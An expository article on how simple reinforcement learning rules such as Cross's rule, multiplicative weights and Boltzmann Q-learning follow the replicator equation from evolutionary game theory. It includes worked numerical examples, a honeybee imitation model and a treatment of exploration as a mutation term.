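# Reinforcement learning as selection and mutation among strategies, and what this shows about groups of learners

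## Policies, populations and the replicator equation

In reinforcement learning, a learner, usually a computer program, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually takes the actions that bring higher rewards more often. Natural selection changes a population in a similar way, since types that reproduce faster make up a growing share of it. For some simple learning rules, the probabilities with which one learner picks its actions change by the same equation as the shares of competing types in an evolving population. The economists Börgers and Sarin gave the first proof of this, for a learner whose updates are very small, in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997), and offered it as "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". Computer scientists have since used the equation to analyse what happens when several programs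 learn at once.

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, write that learning in a single agent is equivalent to evolutionary dynamics among the strategies open to that agent, "with a particular form of mutation". They conclude from this that evolution between agents "can be seen as a form of multi-level selection". In biology, that term means selection that acts at once on units and on the larger units that contain them, such as cells and the animals they make up.

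Mintz and Fu make two claims that need different kinds of support. The first, that learning in one agent matches evolution among its strategies, is mathematical. It can be checked by deriving how a learning rule changes the probabilities of the agent's strategies and comparing the result with the replicator equation from population biology. Mintz and Fu cite two earlier papers for this claim, Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003) and Kianercy and Galstyan (2012). The second claim, that selection among agents is therefore multi-level, is an inference about how to describe a group, and they cite nothing for it. It depends on the first claim, because if the strategies inside an agent do not undergo selection, the only level of selection is among agents. Someone could accept the equation and still doubt whether probabilities inside a learner are units in the biologist's sense.

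Mintz and Fu are more cautious in the appendix to the same paper than in its introduction. They derive the equation there for a simplified version of one method, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. They conclude that "some reinforcement learning methods" can be viewed as an evolutionary process between actions within an agent. The qualifier "some" is needed because reinforcement learning covers many methods and each requires its own derivation.

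### The terms on each side

An agent is whatever does the learning. At each step it takes one action from a fixed list and receives a reward, which may vary by chance even when the action stays the same. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks the actions. In many problems the policy depends on the situation, or state, as a chess player's choice of move depends on the position. The correspondence with evolution is simplest when there are no states and the agent faces the same choice at every step. Its policy is then a single list of probabilities that add up to one, and the "strategies" in Mintz and Fu's sentence are its actions.

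The learning rate sets how far one new reward shifts the agent's estimates or its policy. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. An agent that always takes the action with the best record may never discover that another yields more reward, while one that explores all the time gives up reward. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) describe the two usual compromises in their survey of the field, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. The agent can take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise, or it can give every action some probability, with higher probabilities for those that look better.

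In evolutionary models, each member of a population belongs to a type, and a type's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. A type's fitness is the rate at which it reproduces. In *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Tuyls and Nowé (2005) divide an evolutionary process into mutation, which supplies variety, and selection, which favours some varieties over others.

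A strategy's fitness often depends on which other strategies are in the population. Game theory represents this dependence with a payoff matrix, which lists, for every pair of actions i and j, the payoff aᵢⱼ that a player gets from choosing i when the other player chooses j. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Tuyls and Nowé use, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, although both players would get more if both cooperated.

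Classical game theory assumes that the players know this matrix. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* stresses that reinforcement learners have no knowledge of a game. The other player affects what they learn only through the rewards they receive, and the matrix is a tool for the person analysing them.

### The replicator equation

Biologists introduced the replicator equation to describe how shares change under selection:

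dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes, and fᵢ is the type's fitness. The average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share, is f̄ = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ. A type gains share when its fitness is above this average and loses share when it is below. The factor xᵢ appears because growth comes from existing members, so twice as many members with the same fitness advantage add share twice as fast. Dividing both sides by xᵢ gives the growth rate per member, which is the type's fitness minus the average.

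Suppose half of a large population always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, half always defects, and members meet at random. A cooperator earns 3 or 0 with equal chance, so its fitness is 1.5. A defector earns 5 or 1 with equal chance, so its fitness is 3. The average is 2.25. The cooperators' share changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375, and the defectors' share grows at 0.375. Once cooperators are down to a tenth of the population, their fitness is 0.3 against an average of 1.29. They are further below the average than before, but their share falls at a rate of only about 0.1 because so few of them remain.

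Only differences in fitness count. Adding the same amount to every payoff raises each fᵢ and the average alike, and nothing moves differently.

Because of the factor xᵢ, a type whose share is zero has a zero rate of change, whatever its fitness would have been. Tuyls and Nowé conclude that a missing type stays missing. A population made up entirely of cooperators therefore does not change under the equation, even though a single defector would do well in it. Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the equation, but this resting point is not a Nash equilibrium. One can infer that a resting point is a Nash equilibrium of the game only when the population also returns to it after any small disturbance. *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up*, a study of groups whose members learn in different ways, avoids this problem by starting every analysis with all actions in use. The equation contains selection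 but no mutation, so a learner that explores needs an additional term, which is what Mintz and Fu mean by a particular form of mutation.

### Reading the equation as a learner

In the formula, xᵢ can be either a share of a population or the probability that one agent picks action i. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) uses the second reading, in which the relative change in the probability of an action equals the expected payoff of that action minus the expected payoff of the agent's current mix. The table below follows Bloembergen and colleagues' translation between the two sets of terms, with the average added.

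| In a learner | In an evolving population | In the equation |
|---|---|---|
| agent | population | the whole list of x's |
| action | type | i |
| policy | population shares | x₁, …, xₙ |
| expected reward of an action | fitness of a type | fᵢ |
| average reward of the current policy | average fitness | f̄ |

The word "expected" in the fourth row matters because chance averages out in a large population, where many members of each type collect payoffs at the same time. A single learner takes one action, gets one reward, and does not learn what reward the other actions would have given. Its policy therefore changes in jumps that follow the equation's smooth path only on average, and it stays close to that path only if each jump is tiny. This is why Börgers and Sarin's result holds in the limit of small jumps. The working-paper version gives conditions under which the learning model coincides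 with the replicator process, and treats separately the case in which those conditions fail.

In the worked example, members of one population met each other. Two agents who play against each other correspond to two populations in the dictionary, and the fitness of an action in one population depends on the shares of actions in the other.

### A population inside one agent

In this correspondence, the whole population is inside a single agent. An agent with three actions and the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) corresponds to a population with 50% of its members in one type, 30% in another and 20% in the last. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* that drawing a member at random from that population is the same operation as drawing an action from that policy. Börgers and Sarin described a "population of ideas" in the decision maker's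 mind, with some predominant and others given less attention as experience accumulates.

The population image is helpful but easy to take too far. The agent in the example stores only three numbers. It does not hold many copies of ideas, and nothing in it is born or dies. When an action earns a low reward, the only effect is that its probability goes down. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) bases the identification on the fact that the same equations govern population shares and a player's probabilities. Each member of the matching population plays one fixed action and does not learn.

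Births and deaths are an extra assumption, and making it can change how the learner behaves. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2016) models a learner that gradually forgets old payoffs as a finite population of ideas. From time to time, two ideas each play against the same randomly chosen opponent. One then replaces the other with a probability that depends on their payoffs, adjusted in favour of rare ideas to represent the forgetting. With an unlimited number of ideas, this process reproduces the ordinary learning equation. With a finite number, chance alone can wipe out an idea, which then never returns, whereas the learning equation with forgetting leads to a state in which every action keeps some probability.

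Biologists would also object to the word "evolution" here. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* lists the features that John Maynard Smith considered necessary for evolution, which are multiplication, inheritance and variability. It argues on that basis that "Neural Darwinism", a theory in which brain development selects among neurons and connections without repeatedly generating new variants, does not qualify. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places this kind of selection from an existing stock halfway between ordinary hill-climbing and a true evolutionary search. An agent with a fixed list of actions falls short on the same grounds, since learning changes the weights on the list and never adds to it. The word "equivalent" in Mintz and Fu's sentence is defensible for the equation of motion, but not for copying or inheritance.

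### Other ways of combining learning and evolution

Evolution enters this literature in at least three ways, and Mintz and Fu's introduction briefly mentions all of them. In the work that follows Börgers and Sarin, evolution is a model of learning. The program runs an ordinary learning rule, and the analyst uses an equation from biology to predict where its policy will go. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* uses the replicator equation this way, in place of simulated learners. Researchers can also work from the equation to the program. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) start from evolutionary game theory and design two variants of a learning algorithm, one of them simple enough for proofs about the differential equations that describe it.

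An evolutionary algorithm, by contrast, is a procedure that a computer actually carries out. The computer generates many candidate solutions, such as complete sets of weights for a neural network, and scores each one. It then copies the better ones with random changes, discards the rest, and repeats. These candidates do multiply and disappear, and none of them has to learn anything while it exists. According to Mintz and Fu, most research that combines evolution with reinforcement learning aims to compare and improve algorithms, and has little to do with the theory of either.

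Another case is the evolution of agents that learn. Agents learn during their lives, reproduce and die, and their offspring inherit some trait from them. Mintz and Fu's own model is of this type, and the trait of interest is how much an agent explores. Births and deaths are now part of the model, but they happen to whole agents, and what an agent passes on is separate from what it has learned.

The claim about multi-level selection belongs to this last setting, and it needs more than the replicator equation for a single learner. Soma and colleagues derive the same equation for a very large population whose members learn nothing from their own rewards. Each member looks at another chosen at random and copies its action with a probability equal to the payoff that member has just received. The share of the population taking each action then follows the replicator equation, so the population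 changes as one learner's policy would. Soma and colleagues say that their derivations do not cover populations of individuals who themselves learn by reinforcement, and they leave the combination of individual learning and imitation to future work. Their result describes selection among the members of a group, while Börgers and Sarin's describes selection among the actions of one agent. When a population of learners evolves, both processes happen together, because policies change inside the agents while reproduction changes which agents there are. Neither result describes how the two processes interact.

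## Learning from reward as selection among actions

Börgers and Sarin proved their result for a learning rule that the economist Cross first applied to business decisions. *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (Cross, 1973) used stochastic learning theory, a branch of mathematical psychology, to model how firms adjust to their markets. Börgers and Sarin trace their version of the rule to Bush and Mosteller, who published the theory in 1951 and 1955. The rule is simple enough that a few lines of algebra connect it to the replicator equation.

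### Cross's rule

A Cross learner stores nothing except its policy, and every reward it receives must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it takes action k and receives the reward r. Its probabilities then change as follows:

xₖ → xₖ + α r (1 − xₖ)

xᵢ → xᵢ − α r xᵢ, for every other action i

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The probability xₖ of the action just taken rises by αr(1 − xₖ), and every other action loses a fraction αr of its own probability. The other actions' probabilities add up to 1 − xₖ, so the gain equals the total loss and the probabilities still sum to 1. The limits on the reward keep αr between 0 and 1, so no probability can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

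For example, a learner has the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a learning rate of 0.1. It tries its third action and receives a reward of 0.8, so the fraction αr is 0.08. The third probability rises from 0.2 to 0.264, while the first falls to 0.46 and the second to 0.276.

Under this rule, a reward never lowers the probability of the action that earned it. Even a small reward of 0.1 makes the action slightly more likely, and a reward of zero does not change the policy. The learner does not compare a reward with an average or with what other actions have earned. The replicator equation's comparison with the average appears only in the average effect of many updates, because a poor action loses probability whenever another action earns a reward.

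### The expected update

Let fᵢ be the expected reward of action i. The learner takes action i with probability xᵢ, and the probability of that action then rises by αfᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it takes some other action j, and the probability of action i then falls by αfⱼxᵢ on average. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the expected change:

E[Δxᵢ] = α [ xᵢ fᵢ (1 − xᵢ) − xᵢ Σ(j≠i) xⱼ fⱼ ]

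Multiplying out the first product gives:

E[Δxᵢ] = α [ xᵢ fᵢ − xᵢ · xᵢ fᵢ − xᵢ Σ(j≠i) xⱼ fⱼ ]

The sum runs over every action except i, and the middle term supplies the missing part. Together they make a sum over all actions:

E[Δxᵢ] = α [ xᵢ fᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ ]

That full sum is the average reward of the current policy, f̄, so:

E[Δxᵢ] = α xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Apart from the factor α, this is the replicator equation. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference fᵢ − f̄ the advantage of action i. The equation is exact for any learning rate, but it describes only the average result of one update from a given policy.

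If the three actions in the example have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the average reward of the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.44. The advantages are therefore −0.24, +0.16 and +0.36. Multiplying each by its action's probability gives expected changes of −0.12, +0.048 and +0.072 per unit of learning rate, which necessarily add up to zero.

Cross's rule gives the same −0.12 directly. When the learner takes the first action, which happens 50% of the time, that action's probability rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average. When it takes the second action, 30% of the time, the first action's probability falls by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When it takes the third, 20% of the time, the first action's probability falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives 0.05 − 0.09 − 0.08 = −0.12. The first action's probability rises every time the learner takes it,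 but the drops when the learner takes other actions outweigh those rises.

### How fast the average reward rises

If the expected rewards stay fixed, the average reward under the replicator equation changes only because the policy changes:

df̄/dt = Σᵢ fᵢ · dxᵢ/dt = Σᵢ xᵢ fᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) = Σᵢ xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last step holds because the policy-weighted advantages sum to zero, so subtracting f̄ from the remaining fᵢ leaves the sum unchanged. The final expression is the variance of the expected rewards under the current policy. In the example, the three changes raise the average reward at a rate of 0.2 × (−0.12) + 0.6 × 0.048 + 0.8 × 0.072 = 0.0624. The policy-weighted sum of the squared advantages is also 0.0624.

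Biologists know this result as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In 1930, Ronald Fisher argued that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. He included sexual reproduction, which makes it harder to say which part of the variance counts. For a learner with a fixed list of actions, all the variance between its actions counts.

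The variance here measures how much the actions differ in expected reward, weighted by how often the learner takes them. It does not include random variation in the reward from a single action. A learner that nearly always takes the same action therefore improves slowly, even if that action is the worst available. With the policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the same rewards, the rate of improvement is about 0.005, less than a tenth of the rate in the example.

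With fixed rewards, the replicator equation also has an exact solution, in which the probability of action i at time t is proportional to its starting probability times exp(fᵢt). The example policy reaches roughly (0.21, 0.37, 0.42) at time 2.7, when the average reward is 0.60, and (0.005, 0.168, 0.827) at time 10, when the average is 0.76. The probability of the second action rises until the average reward exceeds that action's fixed reward of 0.6, and then falls.

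Under the smooth equation, a single learner's average reward rises steadily when rewards are fixed, but the equation gives no such assurance when rewards depend on the shares themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma population of the previous section, selection lowers the average payoff from 2.25, when half the members cooperate, to 1.29, when a tenth do. At the starting point, the variance term still adds 0.5625 per unit of time to the average payoff, but the spread of defectors lowers every type's payoff, at an average rate of 1.3125, so the average payoff falls at a rate of 0.75. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, conclude more generally that a population of this kind does not optimise any fixed objective, because the objective changes with the population. An exact analogy to optimisation exists only for narrow classes of games.

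### What Börgers and Sarin proved

Börgers and Sarin's theorem describes the learner's whole random path, not just its expected update. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the theorem's conditions. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learning rate α shrinks towards zero, and one unit of time contains 1/α updates, so updates become more frequent as they become smaller. Over any fixed, finite time, the learner's random path then converges to the solution of the replicator equation. This solution is the rule's small-step limit. The theorem also covers players whose rewards depend on each other's changing policies.

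A rough calculation shows why the randomness disappears as α shrinks. In one unit of time the learner makes 1/α updates, each of which changes a probability by at most α. The sum of the expected changes does not shrink as α does. The chance deviations partly cancel, as heads and tails do in a long run of coin tosses, and their typical total is at most about the square root of α. With α = 0.01, there are 100 updates per unit of time and the total deviation is on the order of 0.1. With α = 0.0001, there are 10,000 updates and the deviation is on the order of 0.01.

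Averaging over many independent learners does not replace small steps, because large steps spread the learners out and their mean then lags behind the smooth path. Suppose two actions have fixed expected rewards, and let x be the probability of choosing the better one. The expected change in x is proportional to x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5. If chance has moved half the learners to 0.2 and the other half to 0.8, their mean is still 0.5, but x(1 − x) is 0.16 for each of them. The group therefore improves more slowly than a single learner at 0.5 would.

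Soma and colleagues simulated this comparison with ten actions, noisy rewards and 1,000 runs for each setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, Cross learners followed the replicator equation closely and varied little from run to run. At 0.1, they deviated from it and varied widely.

### Why the long run is different

The theorem holds only over a finite stretch of time. Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. In the example, the third action starts with 0.4 times the probability of the first, and the ratio then grows as 0.4 × exp(0.6t). A policy that starts with some probability on every action therefore always ends up on the best one, but the random learner is not guaranteed to do so.

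Once a single action has probability one, Cross's rule can never change the policy again. The learner can move toward certainty on the wrong action, because each reward for a bad action makes the learner more likely to repeat it. In the earlier example, suppose that rewards never vary and the learning rate is as large as possible, α = 1. The learner takes the first action, the worst, with probability 0.5. The reward of 0.2 then raises that probability to 0.6, and a second use raises it to 0.68. The probability that the learner takes the worst action every time is the infinite product 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.68 × 0.744 × …, which is about 0.05.

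Smaller steps make this much rarer. At a learning rate of 0.1, the chance of the same unbroken run is about two in ten trillion. These figures understate the total risk, because a learner can also lock on to a bad action after a mixed start. The total risk also shrinks towards zero as the learning rate does, but some risk remains at any fixed positive rate.

The difference is clearest when two actions are equally good. The replicator equation keeps the ratio between their probabilities constant, but in a Cross learner with positive rewards and a fixed learning rate, the ratio fluctuates until the learner eventually settles on one of the two by chance. Similarly, one of two equally fit types in a finite population can take over without selection in its favour, through a process biologists call random drift.

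Over any fixed period, a small enough learning rate keeps the learner close to the smooth path with a probability as near to one as required, but once the learning rate is fixed, there is always some chance that the learner ends up far from where the equation leads. Population models have the same difficulty. Benaïm and Weibull (2000), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, approximate finite, random populations by differential equations and then work out how the populations' long-run behaviour relates to that approximation. Using the replicator equation to predict where a learner will finally settle requires an argument of this kind in addition to Börgers and Sarin's theorem.

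### A population of imitators as one learner

The correspondence also runs from a population to a learner. In Soma and colleagues' model, imitators copy a random member with a probability equal to that member's payoff. Counting who switches gives the same algebra as Cross's rule. Members who do not yet use action i make up a share 1 − xᵢ. They meet a user of action i with probability xᵢ and copy it with probability fᵢ on average, which adds xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)fᵢ to the share using i. Members who already use i leave it when they copy someone using another action, which subtracts xᵢ times the sum of xⱼfⱼ over the other actions. The net change is xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

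Soma and colleagues conclude that an infinite population of such imitators can equivalently be treated as one reinforcement learning agent. This agent follows what they call Exact Cross Learning, in which the policy moves by the expected update instead of a random one. An ordinary Cross learner stays near the smooth path because its steps are small, but the infinite population can take a full step, with α = 1, because it tries every action many times at once and the randomness averages out.

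Soma and colleagues' main result concerns honeybees. When a swarm needs a new nest, scout bees inspect possible sites and return to show the others where a site is with a waggle dance. A scout dances longer for a site it judged better. In the simplified model they use, the weighted voter model, each bee goes to the site shown by the first dance it comes across. It does not compare sites, and the quality of its own site does not affect whether it switches. Good sites gain support only because their dances last longer, so more bees come across them.

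If the bees mix thoroughly, the chance that a bee next adopts site i is that site's share of all the dancing, xᵢfᵢ / f̄. The site's share therefore changes in one round by:

xᵢfᵢ / f̄ − xᵢ = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) / f̄

This is the replicator equation divided by the average quality, a form named after the biologist John Maynard Smith. Soma and colleagues constructed the learning rule whose expected update is this equation and named it Maynard-Cross Learning. It is Cross's rule with each reward divided by the current policy's average reward. In a swarm of N bees, a single bee shifts the swarm's shares, in expectation, by one such update with a learning rate of 1/N. Soma and colleagues interpret the swarm as one learner that tests N actions in parallel, although no individual bee in the model learns from reward.

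Dividing by the average affects how fast the shares change but not their direction. In the example, the shares change by −0.273, +0.109 and +0.164, about 2.3 times as much as under simple imitation. With fixed qualities, both populations pass through the same sequence of shares, and the bees do so faster because the average quality is below one. The difference in speed is greatest when all the sites are poor and nearly vanishes when they are all close to perfect.

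These results assume an infinite, well-mixed population. Soma and colleagues used simulations to test how much that assumption matters. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with swarms choosing among ten sites whose qualities were spread between 0 and 1, and with some noise in each bee's judgement. Swarms of 500 scouts followed the equation closely and found the best site, while much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one. Real swarms of about 10,000 bees send out roughly 200 to 500 scouts, but Soma and colleagues chose their settings largely arbitrarily and advise reading the result qualitatively.

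The number of neighbours each bee could observe mattered less. Five were enough to keep a swarm of 500 near the predicted path. With only one neighbour, a bee copied whichever bee it met, so the length of the dances had no influence.

In a further experiment, rewards depended on the population. Two feeding sites had equal basic quality, but crowding reduced the quality of one more than the other. With both kinds of imitators and both learning rules, about 80% of choices went to the site less affected by crowding. At that division the two sites were equally good, and neither type had an advantage. The correspondence therefore still holds when rewards depend on how choices are divided, although Fisher's result does not.

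The honeybee result is strong mathematically but weaker as biology, because the model leaves out some of what real scouts do. They sometimes commit to a site without having seen a dance for it, and they use stop signals to interrupt one another. The model's rule also isn't especially efficient. Soma and colleagues tried three variants in which a bee also considers another bee's quality estimate, and all three found the best site faster. They also doubt that Maynard-Cross Learning has much use outside the study of swarms, since better algorithms exist for choosing among fixed options.

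### Other rules with the same limit

Several procedures that were not designed as models of reinforcement lead to the same equation. Multiplicative weights is a standard method for making repeated decisions. It adds up the payoffs of every action over time and chooses with probabilities proportional to the exponential of these totals. In each round this multiplies the probability of action i by exp(ηfᵢ), where η is a step size, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. For small η the result is approximately:

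xᵢ (1 + ηfᵢ) / (1 + ηf̄) ≈ xᵢ + η xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

With fixed payoffs, the match is exact for any step size. After n rounds, the probability of action i is proportional to its starting value times exp(ηnfᵢ), which is the solution of the replicator equation at time ηn. However, the method needs more information than Cross's rule because it uses the payoffs of actions the agent did not take.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) study a wider family of these rules in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*. Players in their model choose the mix of actions that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty, and one choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights. Other penalties give different equations, but some properties of the replicator equation hold for the whole family. For example, players stop using dominated strategies, which are those that do worse than some alternative whatever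 the other players do.

Gradient ascent, another way to learn from reward, changes the action probabilities in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Its basic form requires knowledge of the payoffs, and changes each action's probability by that action's expected reward minus the unweighted average over all actions. *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) shows that making each change proportional to the action's current probability, and weighting the average by the same probabilities, gives exactly the motion of Cross's rule in the small-step limit.

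The table shows the first change that each procedure makes to the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the three-action example. The figures are expected changes per unit of step size or, for the honeybee model, per round.

| Procedure | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule, imitation of success, multiplicative weights with small steps, proportional gradient ascent | −0.120 | +0.048 | +0.072 |
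| Honeybee model | −0.273 | +0.109 | +0.164 |
| Basic gradient ascent | −0.333 | +0.067 | +0.267 |

Basic gradient ascent differs from the other rules in the table in more than speed. Under it, the second action gains a quarter as much as the third, compared with two thirds as much under the other rules. It can also introduce an action whose probability is zero if its reward is above the unweighted average, which the replicator equation never does. The other rules resemble selection because they change each action's probability in proportion to its current value. The policy gradient methods that train neural networks use a different calculation again, following the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

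Kaisers and colleagues find the same term in the equations that describe how two more rules change the policy when learning steps are small. One is a regret-minimising rule, which adjusts the policy according to how much more the agent could have earned with another action. For two actions, its equation is the one for Cross's rule divided by a factor that approaches one as the learning rate shrinks. The other is a variant of Q-learning, whose equation has an extra term for exploration.

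The replicator equation therefore applies to more than learning from reward. It describes an agent that observes only its own rewards, a calculation that uses every payoff, and a group of imitators who keep no record of what they have earned. Seeing that a set of probabilities follows the equation is not enough to tell which of these processes is at work.

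## Exploration as mutation in Q-learning

A Cross learner stores only its policy, but a Q-learner stores an estimate of each action's value and computes its policy from those estimates. If all the estimates change at the same average speed, the policy follows the replicator equation with one added term that pushes the probabilities closer together. Mintz and Fu call this term a "particular form of mutation". *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) connected a learner's exploitation of good actions with selection, and its exploration with mutation. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, by Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield, derived the same equation differently. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011), the preprint of the 2012 paper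 that Mintz and Fu cite, gives a short derivation.

### Estimates and choices

After taking action i and receiving a reward r, a Q-learner moves that action's estimate Qᵢ part of the way towards the reward:

Qᵢ → Qᵢ + α (r − Qᵢ)

With a learning rate α of 0.1, a reward of 0.8 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.53. The estimate is a running average in which recent rewards count most. The estimates for the other actions don't change. In problems with states, Q-learning also credits an action with the discounted value of the state it leads to. When the learner faces the same choice every time, this credit is the same for every action, so the stateless version leaves it out.

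Boltzmann choice turns the estimates into a policy:

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(Qₖ/T)

The temperature T has the same units as the reward. If one action's estimate is 1 higher than another's, the learner takes the higher-rated action 2.7 times as often at T = 1, 7.4 times as often at T = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at T = 0.1. Only differences between estimates affect the policy, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the policy unchanged.

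The derivation needs a smooth formula of this kind. Under the other common scheme, epsilon-greedy, the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise picks at random, so the policy jumps whenever a different action's estimate becomes the highest.

### From estimates to a policy equation

Kianercy and Galstyan first replace the separate updates with continuous motion. They divide time into short intervals, let the learner sample its actions during each one, and update every estimate at the end with the average reward of its action. As the intervals shrink, each estimate moves smoothly towards the expected reward fᵢ:

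dQᵢ/dt = α (fᵢ − Qᵢ)

The rest of the derivation relies on the factor α being the same for every action, however rarely the learner takes it. Ordinary Q-learning does not meet this condition.

The next step is to take the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula, which gives ln xᵢ = Qᵢ/T − ln Σₖ exp(Qₖ/T), and differentiate it with respect to time:

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = (1/T) [dQᵢ/dt − Σₖ xₖ dQₖ/dt]

An action therefore gains probability when its estimate rises faster than the estimates do on average, weighted by the policy. Substituting the equation for the estimates gives:

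(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = (α/T) [(fᵢ − f̄) − (Qᵢ − Σₖ xₖ Qₖ)]

The first bracket is the advantage of action i. The second still contains the estimates, but the Boltzmann formula makes it possible to write them in terms of probabilities. It implies that Qᵢ − Qₖ = T ln(xᵢ/xₖ) for any two actions, so the second bracket equals T Σₖ xₖ ln(xᵢ/xₖ). Measuring time in units of T/α removes the factor in front, which leaves:

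dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(fᵢ − f̄) − T Σₖ xₖ ln(xᵢ/xₖ)]

The part with the advantage, xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), is the selection term, and it is exactly the replicator equation. The rest is the entropy term. Entropy, H = −Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is zero for a learner that always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

The sum in the entropy term equals ln xᵢ + H. Bloembergen and colleagues explain that the term compares one action's contribution to the entropy with the entropy of the whole policy. It raises the probability of actions that are rare by this measure and lowers the probability of common ones, regardless of their rewards.

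The table shows the equation applied to the three-action example from the previous section, with the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), expected rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and a temperature of 0.5.

| Rate of change | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection term | −0.120 | +0.048 | +0.072 |
| Entropy term | −0.084 | +0.026 | +0.058 |
| Total | −0.204 | +0.074 | +0.130 |

Both terms favour the third action here because it is the best and the rarest. Once it becomes common, the entropy term works against it.

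The equation can also be written as a replicator equation with an adjusted reward, gᵢ = fᵢ − T ln xᵢ. Since the logarithm of a probability is negative, the adjustment is a bonus that grows as an action becomes rarer. At T = 0.5, an action with probability 0.5 has a bonus of 0.35, while one with probability 0.01 has a bonus of 2.3. The bonus describes how Boltzmann choice changes the policy, and the learner never receives it as reward.

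### Where the policy settles

With fixed rewards, the policy stops changing when all the adjusted rewards are equal. This happens when each probability is proportional to exp(fᵢ/T), which is the Boltzmann formula with the true expected rewards in place of the estimates. The policy settles there because each estimate approaches the expected reward of its action, and the learner keeps choosing by the same formula. In the three-action example, the policy settles at about (0.15, 0.34, 0.51). Without the entropy term, the replicator equation would end with all the probability on the third action.

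For two actions whose expected rewards differ by 1, let x be the probability of the better one. The equation becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The bracket is zero when x/(1 − x) = exp(1/T). At T = 0.5 this ratio is 7.39, and the probability of the better action settles at 0.88. At T = 1 the ratio is 2.72, and the probability settles at 0.73. If T = 0.5 and the learner starts with a probability of 0.95 on the better action, the bracket is about −0.47, so the probability falls towards 0.88. Exploration then lowers the average reward, although the learner already favours the better action.

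The size of the rewards also affects which policy a Q-learner settles on. Doubling every reward leads it to the same policy as halving its temperature would. Under the replicator equation, doubling every reward only makes the policy move twice as fast along the same path. Tuyls and colleagues' model keeps the temperature constant, but a learner that gradually lowers its temperature can move its resting policy closer to the best action.

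Kianercy and Galstyan show that the motion lowers a quantity resembling the free energy of a physical system:

Φ = −Σᵢ fᵢxᵢ + T Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ

The free energy is minus the average reward, minus T times the entropy, so a learner can lower it by getting more reward or by spreading its choices more evenly. For the two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0 and T = 1, the free energy is −1 if the learner always takes the better action and −1.19 if it takes both equally often. It is lowest, at −1.31, when the learner takes the better action with the resting probability of 0.73.

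The fall in free energy corresponds to Fisher's result about selection. A short calculation gives its rate:

dΦ/dt = −Σᵢ xᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

Here ḡ is the policy-weighted average of the adjusted rewards. The free energy therefore falls at a rate equal to the variance of the adjusted rewards, which at T = 0 is Fisher's result. Both results require fixed rewards. When other agents are also learning, each agent's free energy formula keeps changing, and exploration can alter where the group ends up.

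As in the replicator equation, a policy that puts all its probability on one action is a resting point. Kianercy and Galstyan show that these points are unstable at any temperature above zero. If an action has even a tiny probability, the bonus for rarity eventually outweighs any finite disadvantage in reward. A Boltzmann learner with finite estimates gives every action some probability, so it never starts at one of these points.

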